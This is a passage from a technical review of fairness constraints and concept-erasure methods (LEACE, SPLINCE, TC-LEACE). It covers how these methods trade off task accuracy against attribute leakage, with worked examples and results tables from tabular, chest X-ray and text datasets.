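Class-conditional invariance avoids the bound because a perfect diagnosis satisfies it. An imperfect diagnosis that satisfies it still conflicts with calibration. In the example with equalized odds, 24 of the 31 flagged people in the first group are ill, but only 8 of the 17 in the second, so a flagged patient's chance of disease is 77% in one group and 47% in the other. Chouldechova proved in 2017 that this happens with any imperfect yes-or-no classifier that has equal error rates across groups with different prevalence. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates the result.

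Scores have the same problem. Under class-conditional invariance, the formula for flag rates also holds for average scores:

difference in average score = (average score of the ill − average score of the healthy) × difference in prevalence

Calibration requires the groups' average scores to differ by exactly the difference in prevalence. The term in brackets must then equal 1, which happens only if the model gives every ill patient a risk of 100% and every healthy patient a risk of 0%.

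Petersen and colleagues note that a hospital can aim for equal error rates in its final decisions without requiring whole distributions of risk to match across groups, which is a much stronger requirement.

Equalizing error rates can also mean levelling down. Matsui Smola and Smola computed the best possible yes-or-no rules from the scores of ordinary classifiers on two income datasets and one dataset of US defendants. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, making error rates exactly equal left predictions no better or worse for the group that was harder to predict, and made them worse for the group that was easier to predict.

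Class-conditional invariance can also hide differences in severity. Suppose half of the ill patients in the first group have severe disease, but only a fifth of those in the second do. A representation that records severity as "high" or "low" will then have different distributions among the ill patients in the two groups. If each group has 100 ill patients, the network can make the distributions match only by recording the wrong severity for at least 30 patients in total, for example by marking 30 severe cases in the first group as "low". Two equally ill patients may then get different representations because of their group. The same applies to subtypes of a disease and to images that are harder to read in one group.

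An invariant representation can require a network to treat similar patients differently. Petersen and colleagues argue that people who worry about encoded race or sex usually want an invariant model instead, one whose prediction would stay the same if only the patient's race or sex changed. But it is hard to say what else would change as a result. A "male version" of a woman's chest X-ray might need a different torso, organs and presentation of the disease. Adjusting all of these leads back to class-conditional invariance, and adjusting only some requires a complete and correct account of how sex affects the image.

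An advantage of class-conditional invariance is that it still holds when prevalence changes. Suppose two groups both have a prevalence of 20%, and a classifier flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in each, or 24 people in every 100. If prevalence in the first group rises to 30% and the disease looks the same as before, the error rates do not change, but the classifier now flags 31 people in every 100 in the first group and still 24 in the second. Marginal invariance fails because each group's overall distribution is a mixture of its ill and healthy patients, and the first group now has a larger share of ill patients.

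Parikh and colleagues confirmed this by training on data in which the groups had equal prevalence and testing on data in which their prevalence increasingly differed. The gap in flag rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal invariance, while the gap in error rates stayed small with class-conditional invariance, moving from 0.05 to 0.03. If the appearance of the disease also changes, neither property is guaranteed to hold.

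### Testing both kinds of invariance

Parikh and colleagues ran their main experiments on five tabular datasets and on chest X-rays from CheXpert. The models predicted high income (Adult), high-level occupation (Dutch), violent crime rates in US communities, credit default in Taiwan, and reoffending among US defendants (COMPAS). On the X-rays, they predicted oedema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart. The sensitive attribute was sex, except in COMPAS, where it was race, and in the crime data, where it was whether a community's share of Black residents was below the median.

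To create large differences in prevalence, the team deleted half or three quarters of the positive cases from whichever group had fewer in the tabular data, and half of the women's positive images in the X-ray data. They compared standard training with marginal and class-conditional versions of fair normalizing flows, a method that reshapes each group's representations until their distributions match. They then trained several probes, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, on separate data and reported the most successful one.

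The table shows averages over three runs with half of the positive cases deleted. Each cell gives the results for standard training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order.

| Dataset | AUROC for the task | Best probe's AUROC for the attribute | Gap in flag rates | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
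| Dutch | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, oedema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
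| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch data. After the deletions, 20% of the women and 62% of the men in the training set had a high-level occupation. Marginal invariance made the flag rates almost equal, but AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71, the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the share of wrong predictions rose from 18% to 36%. Because prevalence differs by 42 points, the bound requires an average error rate of at least about 21% across the two groups, so marginal invariance could not match standard training's 18%.

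The bound explains only part of the loss in AUROC. Matching only the distributions of the final scores made the flag rates just as equal, but AUROC fell to 0.81 rather than 0.71. More than half of the loss therefore came from changing the whole representation. Sex also remained easy to detect among people with the same outcome, with the best probe reaching an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.77 under standard training. To make the overall distributions match despite unequal prevalence, the method had to represent men and women with the same outcome differently.

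The other tabular results are mostly similar. Marginal invariance lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 and widened the equalized-odds gap in four of the five datasets (all but COMPAS). But the size of the gap depends on the threshold. On Adult, it was 0.40 at the threshold the team had selected but 0.06 at 0.5, where the model flagged few people in either group.

Class-conditional invariance lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 and narrowed the equalized-odds gap on every dataset except the crime data, which had only 400 test cases. These figures are less reliable than the marginal ones, because the paper's appendix lists individual runs with class-conditional gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 for Adult, while the main results report 0.08.

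### Why the X-rays lost so little

On the X-rays, even marginal invariance lowered AUROC by only about 0.01, and it halved the equalized-odds gap. The drop was small partly because prevalence differed much less between the groups. In the oedema test set, 20.5% of the women's images and 30.9% of the men's were positive, so the bound sets a minimum average error rate of only about 5%, and a classifier with an AUROC of 0.84 already makes far more errors than that.

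The formula for flag rates explains the narrower gap in error rates. At an AUROC of 0.84, the true-positive rate typically exceeds the false-positive rate by about 0.5. When prevalence differs by 10 points, flag rates must therefore differ by about 5 points for error rates to be equal. Under standard training they differed by 15 points, so the classifier flagged men too often relative to women. Class-conditional invariance reduced the difference to 5 points, and marginal invariance reduced it to 1. A 1-point difference is less than equal error rates require, but it is closer to 5 than the original 15 was.

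Both marginal and class-conditional invariance made calibration worse. For oedema, standard training predicted average risks within about one percentage point of the true rate for each sex. Marginal invariance overestimated women's average risk by 7 points and underestimated men's by 3, while class-conditional invariance overestimated women's by 5 and underestimated men's by 2.

The loss in AUROC was small partly because removal was incomplete. No method reached exact invariance on any dataset, and on the X-rays the best probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.64. After adversarial training, a more popular approach, that figure was about 0.95, although the gaps in flag rates and error rates shrank. In a smaller trial on oedema with one run per setting, a nonlinear eraser called Obliviator reduced the probes' AUROC to 0.50–0.51, but AUROC for the diagnosis fell from 0.84 to about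 0.75. Another method, which penalises differences between the groups' distributions, brought the probes close to chance in its best setting, with a smaller drop in diagnostic AUROC, to between 0.80 and 0.82.

The artificial differences in prevalence limit what these experiments can show about hospitals. The test sets imply that, before the deletions, about 34% of the women's images and 31% of the men's were positive for oedema, and about 16% of both for an enlarged heart. The deletions therefore created almost all of the difference. Deleting cases at random changes how common a disease is without changing how it looks, how doctors label it or how radiographers take the image, but in real data these often differ together. The main conflict also appears without deletions. On the unaltered Dutch data, where 33% of women and 63% of men had a high-level occupation, marginal invariance still gave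 an AUROC of 0.71 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.27.

### Removing only the excess

Parikh and colleagues accept that a model creates a real risk of shortcuts when it encodes more about race and sex than the diagnosis itself reveals. They recommend reducing this information to the smallest amount that keeps predictions accurate, robust and fair. In their test set, a perfect diagnosis of oedema would predict sex with an AUROC of only 0.55, but probes reached 0.98 on the representations from standard training. Class-conditional invariance cut this to 0.60 and lowered AUROC for the diagnosis by just 0.005. They see no reason to prefer marginal invariance over the class-conditional kind.

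Partial removal sometimes worked better than the strongest setting. At medium strength, marginal invariance on the X-rays gave equalized-odds gaps of 0.02 for oedema and 0.01 for an enlarged heart, compared with 0.05 for both at full strength. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from invariance because their methods left some of the demographic information in place.

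## Linear erasure and what it takes from the task

Linear erasure aims only for linear guardedness, meaning equal average representations across groups, and not for marginal invariance. It takes little compute, because a hospital can calculate the edit from the averages and covariances of embeddings it already has, without retraining the network. But if the attribute is associated with the diagnosis, even this modest edit removes some information about the diagnosis. A representation of just two numbers is enough to show what is lost.

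### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, so its average output for women equals its output for the average of their representations. If men and women have the same average representation, every linear probe gives both groups the same average output.

Individual outputs still vary, but this variation can't lower the probe's loss. The usual training objectives, such as squared error and the logistic loss, are convex, so each further step away from the right answer adds at least as much loss as the step before it. Suppose a probe should output 1 for women, and outputs 0.2 for one woman and 0.8 for another. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. If the probe had output 0.5 for both women, the average squared error would have been only 0.25.

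The proof in *LEACE* relies on this property, called Jensen's inequality. Replacing each patient's output with the average output of the patient's group never raises the loss. If the groups share one average representation, the replacement gives everyone the same output, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a probe can lower the loss by starting from the best constant guess and moving its weights slightly in the direction of the difference.

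Erasers usually work with an equivalent condition, zero covariance between the attribute and every number in the representation. For an attribute Z that is 0 or 1, the covariance with the i-th number is

Cov(xᵢ, Z) = P(Z = 1) × (average of xᵢ when Z = 1 − overall average of xᵢ)

This is zero exactly when the group's average matches the overall one.

The guarantee has limits even for linear models. It covers only convex losses, and He and colleagues point out that a linear score can still rank patients by the attribute better than chance, although a probe fitted to the same data would output a constant. It also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. For new patients, the groups' average representations nearly match, and the mismatch tends to be larger when the representation has many dimensions and the fitting sample is small.

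### INLP, RLACE and SAL

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe for the attribute, deletes the direction that the probe used, and repeats the process on what remains, so the number of deleted dimensions grows with each round. *LEACE* reports an experiment on erasing part of speech (18 categories, such as noun and verb) from the language model BERT. After twenty rounds of INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, a probe still did better than always guessing the most common category, whereas the LEACE method needed to delete only 17 dimensions.

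RLACE deletes a fixed number of directions using a projection trained against a linear probe, which is itself trained to recover the attribute. It almost completely erased gender from BERT, but took roughly a hundred times as long as LEACE.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL) computes, without a probe, the directions in which the representation covaries with the attribute. It then removes them with an orthogonal projection, which moves each point to the nearest point that has no component along those directions. With suitable settings, this achieves exact linear guardedness, and removing one direction is enough for an attribute with two values.

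### LEACE step by step

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also deletes as few directions as it can, but it chooses where the points land so as to change the representation as little as possible. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the average representation μ from every patient's representation x.
2. Whiten the result, which means rescaling and mixing the numbers until they are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1.
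3. Find the directions in which the whitened numbers covary with the attribute, and project them out.
4. Undo the whitening and add the average back.

As a single formula, with Σ for the covariance matrix of the representation,

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula centres x, whitens it, uses the projection P to keep only the part that covaries with the attribute, converts that part back to the original units, and subtracts it from x. If some entries of x are redundant, Σ has no inverse, so the formula uses a pseudoinverse instead.

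For an attribute with two values the formula becomes simpler. Let c be the list of covariances between each number and the attribute. Then

r(x) = x − c · g(x) / Var(g), where g(x) = cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The term g(x) is the prediction from an ordinary linear regression of the attribute on the representation, minus its average. LEACE moves every patient's representation along the same direction, c, by an amount proportional to how strongly the representation suggests the attribute. A hospital needs attribute labels to fit the formula but not to apply it to new patients, whereas the subtraction that Kim and colleagues used on chest X-ray embeddings needs each patient's recorded attribute.

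*LEACE* proves that, among all erasers that multiply the representation by a matrix and add a constant, its eraser achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change. The result holds for every distance based on an inner product, including ordinary Euclidean distance. An orthogonal projection can do worse, even though it always moves a point to the nearest place on a given plane, because guardedness determines only which directions must be removed and a different plane may be better. LEACE uses the correlations between the representation's numbers to find a better plane.

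The size of the edit matters most when the rest of the model keeps running unchanged. The LEACE researchers erased part of speech at every layer of several language models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The smallest LLaMA model went from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, while predicting each token from its overall frequency alone gives 2.90. A researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech, because much of the damage came from the method.

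### A representation of two numbers

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, and each patient's representation is the pair (W, Z). W is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Z is 1 if the patient has the attribute and 0 if not. Half the patients have the attribute. The disease affects 75% of them and 25% of the rest.

W and Z each have a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.125, so c is (0.125, 0.25). Because the representation contains Z itself, the regression predicts Z perfectly, and g(x) is simply Z − 0.5. LEACE therefore subtracts (0.5, 1) × (Z − 0.5) from each pair. The second number becomes 0.5 for everyone. The first becomes

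W − 0.5(Z − 0.5)

| Patients | How many | First number before | First number after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, Z = 0 | 75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Healthy, Z = 1 | 25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Ill, Z = 0 | 25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Ill, Z = 1 | 75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The group averages are now equal:

Z = 1: 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × (−0.25) = 0.5

Z = 0: 0.25 × 1.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.5

LEACE lowered the value for everyone with Z = 1 by 0.25 and raised it for everyone else by 0.25, which cancelled the difference that unequal prevalence had produced. The gap between ill patients with Z = 1 and healthy patients with Z = 0 shrank from 1 to 0.5, and these pairs make up 56% of all pairings of an ill patient with a healthy one. The gap between ill patients with Z = 0 and healthy patients with Z = 1 widened to 1.5, but these make up only 6% of the pairings. Within each group, the gap between ill and healthy patients is still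 1.

Z has not disappeared either. Among ill patients, those with Z = 1 now have the value 0.75 and those with Z = 0 have 1.25, and the two groups of healthy patients differ by the same amount. Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can work out Z from the value. Here a nonlinear classifier can do so without the diagnosis, because all four values are different.

So far, every ill patient is still above 0.5 and every healthy one is below it, so a threshold at 0.5 separates them perfectly. The same threshold flags 75 patients in one group and 25 in the other, so equal averages do not guarantee demographic parity.

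Real embeddings are noisier. Suppose the first number is W plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. LEACE makes the same shift as before, but the smaller gap now causes errors. The best linear classifier on the original pair detects the disease with an AUROC of 0.95, partly because Z helps predict the disease. Deleting the second number would remove that cue and lower the AUROC to 0.92. LEACE instead lowers it to 0.83. The additional drop comes from altering the first number, which contained no information about Z beyond what could be inferred from the disease.

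He and colleagues derive a formula for this kind of loss. It assumes that the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four kinds of patient, and that ill and healthy patients are equally far apart in both groups. If that distance is Δ standard deviations and prevalence differs by β, the AUROC for the commoner cross-group pairs falls from Φ(Δ/√2) to

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example Δ is 2 and β is 0.5, so the AUROC for these pairs drops from 0.92 to 0.76. As β approaches 1, it approaches 0.5. The rarer cross-group pairs become easier to separate, with 1 + β in place of 1 − β, but they are too few to make up the difference.

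### Why a better linear eraser cannot avoid this

The shift in the example is not peculiar to LEACE. Take any linear score for the disease. In the group with Z = z, let m_z be the average score of healthy patients, d_z the extra score that ill patients get on average, and π_z the prevalence. The whole group then averages m_z + π_z d_z. Linear guardedness requires this to be the same in both groups, so

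m₁ − m₀ = π₀d₀ − π₁d₁

If the score separates ill patients from healthy ones equally well in both groups, the right-hand side is −0.5 in the example, so healthy patients with Z = 1 must score 0.5 lower than healthy patients with Z = 0, and they do. An eraser could instead make the score respond more weakly to the disease in the group where the disease is more common. Either way, the average score of patients with the same diagnosis depends on Z.

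He and colleagues prove more generally that when the disease and the attribute are associated, no linear score on a linearly guarded representation can distinguish ill from healthy patients on average without also revealing something about the attribute among patients who share a diagnosis. This is the linear counterpart of the conflict between marginal and class-conditional invariance. They respond with a version of LEACE that equalises averages only among patients with the same diagnosis.

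How much this matters depends on the strength of the association. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT embeddings of Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labelled by occupation and gender. This seemed to do little harm to the task, as accuracy in predicting occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often the classifier recognised women and men in the same occupation, measured as a root mean square over occupations, fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

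When they refitted the occupation classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement in the gap. The refitted classifier still satisfied the guarantee, but equal average scores for men and women overall do not ensure that a classifier treats male and female nurses similarly, and nothing in training a new classifier keeps those differences small.

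### Keeping the covariance with the task

LEACE tries to change the representation as little as possible, but it never looks at the task. In the two-number example it reduced the difference between the average ill patient and the average healthy one from 1 to 0.75. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose an eraser that protects this difference. They first called it SPLICE, and later papers call it SPLINCE. It has to satisfy two constraints:

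Cov(r(x), Z) = 0

Cov(r(x), W) = Cov(x, W)

SPLINCE places two constraints on the map it applies to the representation. The first is linear guardedness, and the second is that the covariance between each number in the representation and the task label stays unchanged. Among the maps that satisfy both, SPLINCE chooses the one that distorts the representation least. A solution exists unless the representation covaries with the task and the attribute along the same direction, because removing one covariance would then remove the other.

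In the noise-free example, let t be the number that LEACE produced, minus 0.5. SPLINCE turns the pair into

(0.5 + (4/3)t, 0.5 + (2/3)t)

The average ill patient and the average healthy one are 1 apart on the first number and 0.5 apart on the second, as they were originally. But both numbers are rescaled copies of LEACE's number. Ill patients with Z = 1 and healthy patients with Z = 0 are now 0.67 apart instead of 0.5, but every other gap has grown by the same factor, and so would any noise. The edit is also larger, with an average squared change of 0.42, compared with 0.31 for LEACE.

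This illustrates a theorem of Holstege and colleagues. If two linear erasers collapse the same directions, an unregularised linear classifier retrained on either one's output will make the same predictions. Each output is a linear transformation of the other, so any weights for one have an equivalent for the other. He and colleagues note that LEACE and SPLINCE collapse the same single direction when the attribute has two values. They add that SPLINCE must leave the attribute detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, because it preserves a linear signal of the disease.

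SPLINCE can still help when the classifier can't freely adjust its weights. Regularised training penalises large weights, so a classifier may not fully amplify a signal that the eraser has shrunk. A prediction layer that isn't retrained has weights fitted to the original scale, and SPLINCE keeps the average difference they rely on. In language models, the layers after an edit likewise normally stay as they were. Holstege and colleagues applied SPLINCE to Llama models, aiming to remove stereotypes about which gender does which job while keeping factual gender, such as the fact that a waitress is a woman.

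### Comparing erasers at equal leakage

An eraser can seem to do little harm to the task because it erased less of the attribute, so a fair comparison holds the remaining leakage roughly fixed. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared seven existing erasers in settings where a linear probe measured less than 10% leakage, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect prediction of the attribute. They then trained a new linear classifier for the task and reported its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of task label and attribute.

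The experiments used four datasets. Waterbirds has photographs of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the attribute to erase is the background. The second is a subset of Bias in Bios that contains only surgeons and nurses, with gender as the attribute. The third is a set of tweets, where the task is to tell whether the writer had mentioned another user and the attribute is dialect. The fourth is a set of online comments, where the task is to detect toxicity and the attribute is whether the comment mentions gender or sexual orientation. Except in the Bias in Bios subset, the attribute was balanced across the task labels in the test sets, although the two were strongly correlated in the training sets.

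Pont and Garth's own method tries to separate the task from the attribute before erasing anything. It measures how much better a linear probe for the task does than a constant guess, and how much of that advantage disappears when LEACE removes the attribute. They call the lost advantage "interference". A small neural network then learns to transform the embeddings to reduce interference, and an ordinary eraser removes the attribute. The method summarises the scores for many concepts in a topological diagram, which is why they call it a topological concept representation. With one task and one attribute, only one interference score matters. They also trained a version of the network to erase the attribute directly.

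| Method | Waterbirds | Surgeons and nurses | Tweets | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 57% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| INLP | 28% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| RLACE | 15% | 60% | 51% | 53% |
| LEACE | 14% | 59% | 50% | 53% |
| SPLINCE | 14% | 59% | 50% | 53% |
| Untangling, then LEACE | 74% | 82% | 58% | 61% |
| Untangling, then SPLINCE | 74% | 82% | 58% | 61% |
| Direct erasure by the network | 71% | 87% | 56% | 57% |

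LEACE and SPLINCE gave almost identical results, as the theorem predicts for retrained linear classifiers. On three of the datasets, their worst-group accuracy matched to two decimal places. Pont and Garth regularised their classifiers, which might have favoured SPLINCE, but they standardised the inputs first, which cancels much of the difference in scale. Their experiment doesn't test SPLINCE on a model with a frozen prediction layer.

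Erasing gender can greatly reduce accuracy when gender is strongly associated with occupation, as it is for surgeons and nurses. LEACE lowered overall accuracy on this pair from 97% to 77%, a drop of 20 points, compared with two points across all occupations in the full dataset. Nurses made up about 90% of the women in the training data and 13% of the men, so β is 0.77. Under the assumptions of He and colleagues' formula, the separation between a typical female nurse and a typical male surgeon would fall to less than a quarter of its original size.

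On Waterbirds, LEACE lowered overall accuracy only from 89% to 86%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 57% to 14%. This larger drop had little effect on the overall figure because the test set contained far more land birds than water birds. On the tweets, by contrast, erasure raised worst-group accuracy from 39% to about 50%, presumably because the classifier could no longer rely on dialect as a shortcut, though a coin toss would also get 50% in every group.

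Untangling before erasure improved the result for every eraser on every dataset, by 22 points on average. This is consistent with the limit on linear scores, which concerns averages and allows a classifier to be accurate. In the noise-free example, a threshold still separated ill from healthy perfectly after LEACE. A nonlinear network may bring real embeddings closer to that situation by pulling each class into a tighter cluster, so that LEACE shifts fewer people across the threshold.

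The limit implies that the attribute must remain detectable among people with the same task label, and for surgeons and nurses it remained almost fully detectable. Linear probes trained separately for each profession scored 96% on the leakage scale after untangling and LEACE, compared with 95% after LEACE alone. Nonlinear probes scored about 98% or 99% in both cases without being given the profession. On the comments, untangling reduced the leakage within each label from 33% to 10%. The method therefore preserves the task better at equal linear leakage, but a hospital could not rely on it to hide an attribute from recipients of its embeddings.

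Allowing more leakage also recovered accuracy. On surgeons and nurses, a weaker setting of INLP increased worst-group accuracy to 85%, close to the direct network's 86% under the same looser limit, but leakage rose to about 46%.

The advantage of Pont and Garth's method also depended on the association between dialect and task. When they rebuilt the tweet data so that the two were independent, their method tied with the best existing eraser at 68%. It led by 3 to 4 points when the two labels agreed in 60% to 90% of the training tweets.

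## Erasing only what the diagnosis does not already reveal

LEACE and SPLINCE remove all the information about an attribute that a linear model could use, including what the diagnosis alone reveals. He and colleagues argue that this removes too much when a hospital shares embeddings so that others can predict a diagnosis. The hospital has already agreed to reveal the diagnosis and whatever follows from it, so the eraser should remove only the remaining information about the attribute. Their method is a linear counterpart of class-conditional invariance.

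### What the diagnosis gives away

Suppose recipients of patient embeddings may use them to predict a disease but should not learn a sensitive attribute from them. If the disease and the attribute are associated, anyone who knows the diagnosis can make an informed guess about the attribute, which is called imputation. Conditional leakage is what the embedding reveals about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis.

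Imputation has an exact limit. Pick one patient with the attribute and one without, and guess that the ill one has it. If the disease affects a share π₁ of patients with the attribute and π₀ of the others, the guess is right with probability π₁(1 − π₀) and wrong with probability (1 − π₁)π₀. In all other cases the two patients have the same diagnosis, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore

0.5 + (π₁ − π₀)/2

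If the disease is rarer among patients with the attribute, the attacker reverses the guess and the formula uses the size of the difference. He and colleagues call this value the imputation ceiling. It is 0.60 for the 100 men and 100 women with effusion rates of 40% and 20%. If an embedding reveals nothing about the attribute beyond the diagnosis, no attack on it can exceed the ceiling. An attack that scores above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but there may still be leakage if the score is lower.

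The distinction comes from *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, in which Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records. When they had 5,000 records from the same population and no access to the model, 62% of their hundred most confident guesses were right. Inspecting the model's internals raised this only to 64%. When they had just 50 records, 24% were right without the model and 50% with it. An attacker who knows little about the population can therefore learn about it from the model, so imputation can do harm even when the attacker learns nothing specific to one patient.

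In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call what the task label itself reveals about an attribute "fundamental leakage". They prove that a useful representation always leaks more than this about some other attribute, unless the input determines the label with certainty. For example, an embedding that helps predict a disease usually also shows which healthy patients look borderline, and looking borderline is itself an attribute. He and colleagues aim only to protect one attribute chosen in advance.

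To measure conditional leakage, they give an attacker the true diagnosis along with the embedding and compute the AUROC only over pairs of patients who share a diagnosis. A value of 0.5 means that this attacker did no better than chance, though a better one might.

### Splitting the covariance

LEACE sets the covariance between the embedding E and the attribute to zero. He and colleagues split that covariance in two. Let q be the share of patients who are ill, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares of ill and healthy patients who have the attribute. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average embeddings of ill and healthy patients, and c₁ and c₀ the covariances between embedding and attribute within each diagnosis. Then

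Cov(E, Z) = [q c₁ + (1 − q) c₀] + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The part in brackets is the within-diagnosis signal. The last term comes from the diagnosis. Ill patients have different embeddings from healthy ones and have the attribute more or less often, so the embedding covaries with the attribute even if the attribute does not affect it directly.

In the earlier example, each patient's representation is the pair (W, Z), and the disease affects 75% of patients with the attribute and 25% of the rest. The covariance with the attribute splits as

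(0.125, 0.25) = (0, 0.1875) + (0.125, 0.0625)

The first number only records the disease, so all of its covariance runs through the diagnosis. LEACE removes that covariance anyway.

An eraser that equalises group averages makes the left-hand side of the formula zero, so the two parts on the right must cancel. If the disease and the attribute are associated, and ill and healthy patients still have different average embeddings, the last term is not zero. The bracket then can't be zero either, so the embedding still covaries with the attribute within at least one diagnosis. The only way to avoid this is to erase the average difference between ill and healthy patients, which also erases the linear signal of the disease.

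In the example, the first number after LEACE averages 0.875 for ill patients and 0.125 for healthy ones, so the last term is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.094. The within-diagnosis part is about −0.094, which cancels the last term. It is negative because patients with the attribute now have lower values than others with the same diagnosis.

SPLINCE has the same problem. So does perfect nonlinear erasure, because marginal and class-conditional invariance conflict.

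LEACE can leave a linear trace of the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis, even when the disease and the attribute are unrelated. Suppose a feature is higher in ill patients with the attribute than in ill patients without it, and lower by the same amount in healthy patients with the attribute than in healthy patients without it. If both diagnoses are equally common, the two effects cancel in the overall covariance between the feature and the attribute, so LEACE does not remove the feature.

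### Task-conditional LEACE

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the eraser from He and colleagues, removes c₁ and c₀ and leaves the last term of the formula alone. The hospital estimates both covariances from patients whose diagnosis and attribute it knows. It then follows the steps of ordinary LEACE, but projects out the directions of c₁ and c₀. This deletes at most two directions, whereas LEACE deletes one. TC-LEACE changes the embeddings the least of any linear eraser that removes both within-diagnosis covariances.

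In the two-number example, c₁ and c₀ are both (0, 0.1875), so there is only one direction to delete. The pair becomes

(W, 0.25 + 0.5W)

The first number is unchanged. The second is now the share of patients with the same diagnosis who have the attribute, which is 0.75 for ill patients and 0.25 for healthy ones. Both numbers now depend only on W, so the diagnosis is still perfect, and no classifier can use them to predict the attribute with an AUROC above the ceiling of 0.75.

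In the noisy version of the example, TC-LEACE again leaves the first number unchanged and turns the second into a rescaled copy of it. A linear classifier then detects the disease with an AUROC of 0.92, the same as if the second number had been deleted, compared with 0.83 after LEACE. Real embeddings rarely separate this cleanly, and a nonlinear classifier may still detect group differences among patients with the same diagnosis.

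Earlier methods also used the task label, but during training. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) gives the adversary the task label as an extra input. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate LEACE projection for each task label while training a network that transmits images or speech, then uses the predicted label to choose a projection. TC-LEACE works on embeddings from an already trained model and applies the same formula to every patient, so the hospital doesn't need labels for new patients whose embeddings it releases.

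### Chest tubes in 19,237 X-rays

The medical test in He and colleagues' study is to detect pneumothorax, and the attribute is whether the X-ray shows a chest drain, rather than race or sex. Drains are a known shortcut for this diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most pneumothorax images in its data showed a drain, and that its model did far worse on untreated cases without one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) finds signs of the same shortcut in a newer medical model. Among patients without a pneumothorax, probes on the model's later layers gave those with a drain a higher probability of having the condition.

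The 19,237 images come from CANDID-PTX, a collection from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand in which experts marked the tubes by hand. Pneumothorax appears in 3,196 images, a tube in 1,423, and both in 1,253. So 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one, and the imputation ceiling is 0.886.

He and colleagues divided the patients into a group for the hospital, a group for the attacker and a test group. They fitted the erasers on the hospital's patients, and the attacker trained on erased embeddings from its own patients. For each attack they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, and chose between them using validation data. The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

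| What the reader predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attack only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, among all patients, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

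TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss that LEACE caused for the linear classifier, with almost the same conditional leakage. Neither eraser made the embeddings private, and attacks still scored 0.77. When the team shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis to see what attacks would score by chance, 97.5% of the results were below about 0.578.

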